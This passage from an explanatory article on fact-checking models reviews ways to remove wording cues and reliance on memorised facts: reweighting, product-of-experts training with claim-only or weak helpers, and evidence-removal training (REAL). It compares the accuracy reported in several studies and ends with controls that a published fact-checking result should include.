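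For each phrase, the sum adds the share of its most common label, which is lowest when the labels are equally common. The term λ‖α‖ keeps the weights from growing too large. The verifier then trains as usual, except that its error on claim i is multiplied by 1 + αᵢ.

The weights greatly weakened the cues in the data but changed the verifiers' accuracy much less. The share of "did not" occurrences that were in refuted claims fell from 83% to 35%, and all ten of the strongest cues for "refuted" ended up between 30% and 35%. On the newly written pairs of the symmetric test set, BERT's accuracy rose from 58.3% to 61.6% and ESIM's from 55.9% to 59.3%. On FEVER's own supported and refuted claims, BERT's accuracy fell from 86.2% to 84.6% and ESIM's from 80.8% to 76.0%.

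A model that ignores the cues should lose some accuracy on FEVER, because the development claims contain them too. BERT had scored 28 points lower on the new pairs than on FEVER, and weakening the link between telltale phrases and labels recovered only about three of those points. Perhaps BERT also used cues that a list of phrases doesn't capture, such as how implausible a claim sounds. Or much of the drop may have had other causes, such as the odd style of the invented passages.

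### Learning what the claim can't explain

Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, let a claim-only model find the cues instead of listing phrases. They trained it alongside the main verifier and multiplied the two models' probabilities, a method called product of experts. The combined probability of label y is

p(y) = p_claim(y) · p_main(y) / Σₖ p_claim(k) · p_main(k)

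where k runs over all the labels. Training adjusts the main verifier to raise the combined probability of the correct label. Afterwards the researchers discard the claim-only model and use the main verifier alone.

An example with two labels shows why this works. Suppose the claim-only model has learned that claims with "did not" are refuted 90% of the time, while the main verifier still gives each label a probability of 0.5. A claim pushes the main verifier towards the correct label with a strength of 1 minus that label's current probability. Ordinary training uses the main verifier's own probability, while product of experts uses the combined probability from both models.

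| Training claim | Claim-only probability of correct label | Combined probability | Push, product of experts | Push, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Did not", refuted | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| "Did not", supported | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| No cue | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Of 100 claims containing "did not", 90 are refuted and 10 are supported. In ordinary training, the refuted claims push the verifier towards "refuted" with a total force of 45, and the supported claims push it towards "supported" with a total force of 5, so it learns the cue. With product of experts, both forces are 9 and cancel out. The verifier can improve only by finding something else that separates the 90 claims from the 10, and the claim-only model has already used what it could find in the claim.

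With this method, BERT's accuracy on the newly written symmetric pairs rose from 56.5% to 66.3%, a gain of 70 pairs out of 717 and about three times the gain from reweighting. The effect on FEVER accuracy is uncertain. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues report a slight improvement, from 86.0% to 86.5%. But Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, quote the second figure as 84.5%, which would make it a loss of 1.5 points. Even that loss would be small compared with the gain on the symmetric pairs.

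Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also tried a simpler rule, which shrinks a claim's weight according to how confidently the claim-only model gets it right. Accuracy reached 64.0% on the symmetric pairs but fell to 83.1% on FEVER. The rule may have overcorrected. In the example above, their setting would multiply the weight of each refuted claim by 0.01 and that of each supported claim by 0.81. The ten supported claims would then have nine times the total weight of the 90 refuted ones, and the verifier would start to learn the opposite cue.

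A method that removes one shortcut can leave others in place. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues showed this with MNLI, a large natural language inference dataset. Training against cues in the hypothesis raised BERT's accuracy on MNLI's hard examples from 77.6% to 79.2%. But accuracy fell from 61.9% to 60.4% on HANS, a test set designed to expose reliance on word overlap between premise and hypothesis. HANS accuracy rose to 68.0% only when they added a second helper model for word overlap.

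### When nobody has identified the cue

Researchers have to know about a shortcut before they can build a helper model for it. Sanh and colleagues avoided this requirement by using a model too small to learn much beyond shortcuts. Their "weak learner" was TinyBERT, which has 4 million parameters, compared with 110 million in the main BERT model. They gave it the full input, including the evidence, trained it in the ordinary way, and used it in place of the claim-only model.

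In 43% of 1,000 MNLI training examples that the weak learner got wrong with high confidence, it had predicted a contradiction and the hypothesis contained a negation. In another 43%, it had predicted that the hypothesis follows from the premise, and the two sentences shared many words. So it had learned two well-known shortcuts without anyone specifying them in advance.

The results on FEVER are weaker than those of the claim-only version. The figures are averages over six training runs, in percent.

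| Training of the main model | FEVER | Symmetric pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.6 | 55.1 |
| Product of experts with the weak learner | 82.0 | 60.0 |
| The same, mixed with ordinary training | 85.3 | 57.9 |

The gain of about five points on the symmetric pairs came with a loss of almost four points on FEVER. Results on the symmetric pairs varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues report a single figure for each method on this test, so part of their larger gain could be due to chance.

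The helper also has to be weak. When Sanh and colleagues replaced TinyBERT with a 41-million-parameter model, the main model got 97% of the HANS examples with misleading word overlap right. But it got only 28% of ordinary MNLI examples right, which is worse than guessing among three labels. A stronger helper solves many examples by using the meaning of both sentences, and training then does little to teach the main model to do the same.

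### Do these methods matter for current models?

All these results come from models that are tiny by current standards, and few published tests seem to cover large language models that check facts. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) revisits the method and notes that the additional model increases the compute needed for training.

The methods may not carry over unchanged to today's verifiers. Many are general-purpose models that follow written instructions and have never trained on a fact-checking dataset, so they can't have learned that dataset's cues from its labels, and there is no training step in which to remove them. Memory is the bigger problem for such models, and product of experts is poorly suited to removing it. Claude judged 81% of a sample of AVeriTeC claims correctly without evidence. A claim-only helper that accurate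 would predict most of the training labels correctly and leave the main model to learn from the few unusual examples left, much as the 41-million-parameter helper did.

With better models, the remedies may also be less necessary for wording cues. ALBERT-xlarge, trained on FEVER without any of these methods, did far better on a version of the symmetric test than BERT trained with product of experts.

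### Training with the evidence removed

REAL, the training method that Deng and colleagues propose, is aimed at memory and works on current kinds of models. Each training claim appears twice:

1. With all its sentences, and with the correct verdict and the numbers of the gold evidence sentences as the target.
2. With the gold evidence deleted, and with "not enough information" and no citation as the target.

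If c is the claim, S the sentences, E the gold evidence and y the correct verdict, the training loss is

−log P(y, E | c, S) − log P(not enough information, no citation | c, S without E)

A verifier that answers from memory does well on the first part and badly on the second, because its verdict stays the same when the evidence is removed.

FEVER's gold evidence is incomplete, so deleting it can leave a sentence that still settles the claim. REAL would then train the verifier to abstain even when it has enough evidence. To prevent this, Deng and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-32B to pick out the evidence for each training claim, then added to the gold evidence any sentence that at least two of them chose.

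They trained Llama-3.1-8B only on FEVER and tested it on all four datasets from their removal test. In the next table, "fine-tuned" means the model was trained on the same claims with the evidence always present. Immediate sensitivity is the share of the starting accuracy lost when the cited sentences are removed. All figures are in percent.

| Dataset | Accuracy: untrained | Fine-tuned | REAL | Immediate sensitivity: untrained | Fine-tuned | REAL |
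|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 83.1 | 96.2 | 95.7 | 43.8 | 10.8 | 99.1 |
| SciFact | 82.7 | 90.0 | 89.4 | 47.7 | 9.8 | 92.2 |
| ClimateFEVER | 69.4 | 84.5 | 74.9 | 37.1 | 3.9 | 95.6 |
| Check-COVID | 83.1 | 87.9 | 88.9 | 44.7 | 9.2 | 92.6 |

Deng and colleagues' conclusion that the gain in sensitivity doesn't reduce accuracy holds when REAL is compared with the untrained model. But REAL is almost ten points less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on ClimateFEVER. A stricter comparison is with a model fine-tuned on the extended evidence annotations without the removals, which isolates the effect of the removals. REAL is less accurate than that model on all four datasets, by 0.4 points on FEVER, 1.7 on SciFact, 2.2 on Check-COVID and 9.9 on ClimateFEVER.

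ClimateFEVER's evidence consists of isolated sentences from different articles, and the ordinary model may have got some of the claims right from memory. A verifier that stops relying on memory will lose points on those claims even if it behaves as intended. The verifier may also have become too cautious and abstained on adequate evidence. Counting its abstentions and having people judge whether a sample of the evidence is adequate would show which explanation is right.

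Extending the annotations mainly improved the verifier's citations. On SciFact, the share of claims with both a correct verdict and at least one correct citation rose from 67.4% to 84.9%. Accuracy on verdicts alone rose on three datasets but fell from 77.4% to 74.9% on ClimateFEVER.

### Does a good removal score mean general reliance?

The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning isn't fair, despite the large contrast in results. Deng and colleagues left out all claims that annotators had labelled "not enough information", so the fine-tuned model apparently never saw that label as a correct answer in training and, unsurprisingly, almost never gave it. This may explain why fine-tuning made Llama less sensitive than before. A better control would be a model also trained on FEVER's own "not enough information" claims.

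REAL also trains the verifier on almost the same task it is tested on. Both use a program to delete evidence and count abstention as the correct response, though training deletes the annotated evidence and the test deletes the cited evidence. The verifier could pass by checking whether any sentence closely matches the claim, abstaining if none does, and otherwise taking the verdict from memory. It would then respond almost perfectly to removals. But given the claim that Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers and the invented passage about the Giants, it would find a matching passage and still answer "refuted", because it has memorized that he played for the Lakers.

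Similarly, the model that Aarnes and Setty trained on altered numbers did well only on the kind of test it was trained for. A convincing test of REAL would therefore replace the evidence with a passage that supports the opposite verdict.

Some results suggest that the training does more than teach a trick. The sensitivity carried over to three datasets the model had not trained on, including scientific abstracts. The method also worked on Qwen2.5-7B, raising its immediate sensitivity on FEVER from 60.0% to 99.0%. Each result comes from a single random seed, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

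An older experiment offers more relevant support for the idea that training on examples with evidence removed can help a model recognize evidence that was insufficient to begin with. Aly and colleagues had few "not enough information" claims in FEVEROUS, so they made extra ones for training by deleting a sentence or a table from complete evidence. They then tested RoBERTa on claims that annotators could not settle. Given the annotated evidence, its F1 score for "not enough information" rose from 0.09 to 0.34, which is still poor, while its scores for supported and refuted claims fell by only 0.01 each.

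### Watching for cues during annotation

It is cheaper to keep a cue out of a dataset than to train it out of every model. Aly and colleagues kept checking for cues while their annotators were still writing claims. Their measure was normalised pointwise mutual information, which for a word w and a label l is

log( p(w, l) / (p(w) · p(l)) ) / −log p(w, l)

Normalized pointwise mutual information is 0 if a phrase and a label are unrelated and 1 if they always occur together. Suppose a phrase occurs in 1% of claims, 80% of those claims are refuted, and 20% of all claims are refuted. The measure is then log(0.008/0.002) / −log(0.008), or about 0.29, which is roughly what a cue like "did not" in FEVER would score.

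The strongest association that Aly and colleagues report for FEVEROUS (0.23) is between the refuted label and claims that annotators produced by altering an earlier claim, rather than between a label and a word. Claims that needed information from beyond the starting passage were more often supported (0.17). The published dataset doesn't include how each claim was produced, so a model can't use this information directly. A model might still infer it from the wording, but the claim-only baseline's gain of only two points suggests that this doesn't help much.

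Checking single words can't reveal a cue that depends on a combination of words, or on a claim and its evidence together. It also doesn't address a model's memory of its training data, which probably helped large language models judge FEVEROUS claims without evidence.

Balanced pairs, as in the symmetric set and VitaminC, go further because they prevent a model from succeeding through memory or wording cues alone, though it can still rely on word matching. But they are expensive to write, so Schuster and colleagues used reweighting rather than build a large symmetric training set. Thorne and Vlachos trained FEVER models further on a small number of symmetric pairs. This reduced the models' reliance on the claim but lowered their accuracy on FEVER. They limited the loss with elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the parameters that matter most for the original task. The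 models kept much of the gain, but their accuracy on FEVER didn't fully recover.

### New claims every quarter

Regularly adding new claims to a benchmark is meant to test models on claims they haven't memorized. Rothermel and colleagues add 1,000 claims to VeriTaS each quarter and have promised to do so until at least the end of 2028. For reliable comparisons, they advise using only the latest quarter and excluding any evidence published after the claim. However, a score from last year can't be compared with a new one unless someone reruns the old system on the new claims.

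Renewing the data can also bring back the problem of wording. Only about 0.3% of the collected fact-checks yielded a fully acceptable claim, but half of each quarter's claims should be acceptable, so language models use the fact-checkers' findings to rewrite false claims into true ones. FEVER's annotators similarly altered true sentences to make false ones. A model might learn to recognise the corrected claims by their style.

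Rothermel and colleagues took two precautions. They had language models reword all the claims, true and false, before any were corrected. They then checked whether each corrected claim still sounded like something people would share, and removed 23% of them for being too specific or not worth sharing.

They also tested whether corrected claims were easier to judge than claims that were true from the start. The figures are accuracy percentages, with ratings grouped into three bands.

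| Model | True from the start (147 claims) | Corrected (300 claims) | False (300 claims) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 71.4 | 66.3 | 82.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.4 | 83.7 | 74.7 |

Both models did slightly worse on the corrected claims, although GPT-5.2's squared error was lower on them (0.46 compared with 0.58). These results are somewhat mixed, but they don't suggest that either model exploits a strong stylistic cue.

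The check can't rule out such a cue, because neither model had trained on VeriTaS and had the chance to learn what its corrected claims look like. A general-purpose model would probably have missed the "did not" cue in FEVER for the same reason. Rothermel and colleagues acknowledge that a fine-tuned model might find shortcuts, and that some corrected claims are wordy or unnatural. Training a claim-only baseline on the 25,000 available claims would be an easy way to find out.

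It would also help explain why Gemini 3 Flash did so well without searching on the balanced claims from the first quarter of 2026, which are newer than its training data. It got 81.4% right, while guessing would get about half. Some of those claims depend on older facts, some are implausible, and many come with images or videos that contain clues. Whether style also contributes is unknown. Searching raised the model's accuracy to 90.5%, so the evidence did help.

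### What a fact-checking result should report

No remedy removes every shortcut, so a published score needs controls that show which ones remain.

| Control | What to run | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | Train a simple model on claims and labels, and separately ask the verifier for verdicts without evidence | The simple model detects cues in the wording, and the verifier's own score also includes memory |
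| Evidence only | Train a model on the evidence without the claim | Leaked rulings |
| Gold evidence | Give the verifier the annotators' evidence instead of search results | Errors that come from the search, and verdicts that hardly depend on evidence if the score stays close to the one without it |
| Removed evidence | Delete the cited passages, then delete equally many uncited ones for comparison, and also try passages that call for the opposite verdict | Verdicts that come from memory or wording |
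| Dated evidence | Use only evidence from before the claim, on claims that have some | Help from later events and later fact-checks |
| Confidence intervals | Give an interval for each score and for each difference, and repeat the runs | Differences that are only chance |

Researchers should compute the intervals for the difference in accuracy on the same claims, and report how many verdicts the evidence corrected and how many it made wrong. Suppose evidence raises a verifier's accuracy on 300 claims from 60% to 66%, a gain of 18 claims. If it corrected 18 verdicts and made none wrong, the 95% interval for the gain runs from about 3 to 9 points. If it corrected 60 and made 42 wrong, the interval runs from about −1 to 13 points, so the gain may be due to chance.

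Some of those changes would have happened even with the same evidence, as they did when Pavlíček and colleagues repeated a run. Repeating the run with unchanged evidence shows how many changes to subtract before counting the rest as signs of reliance.
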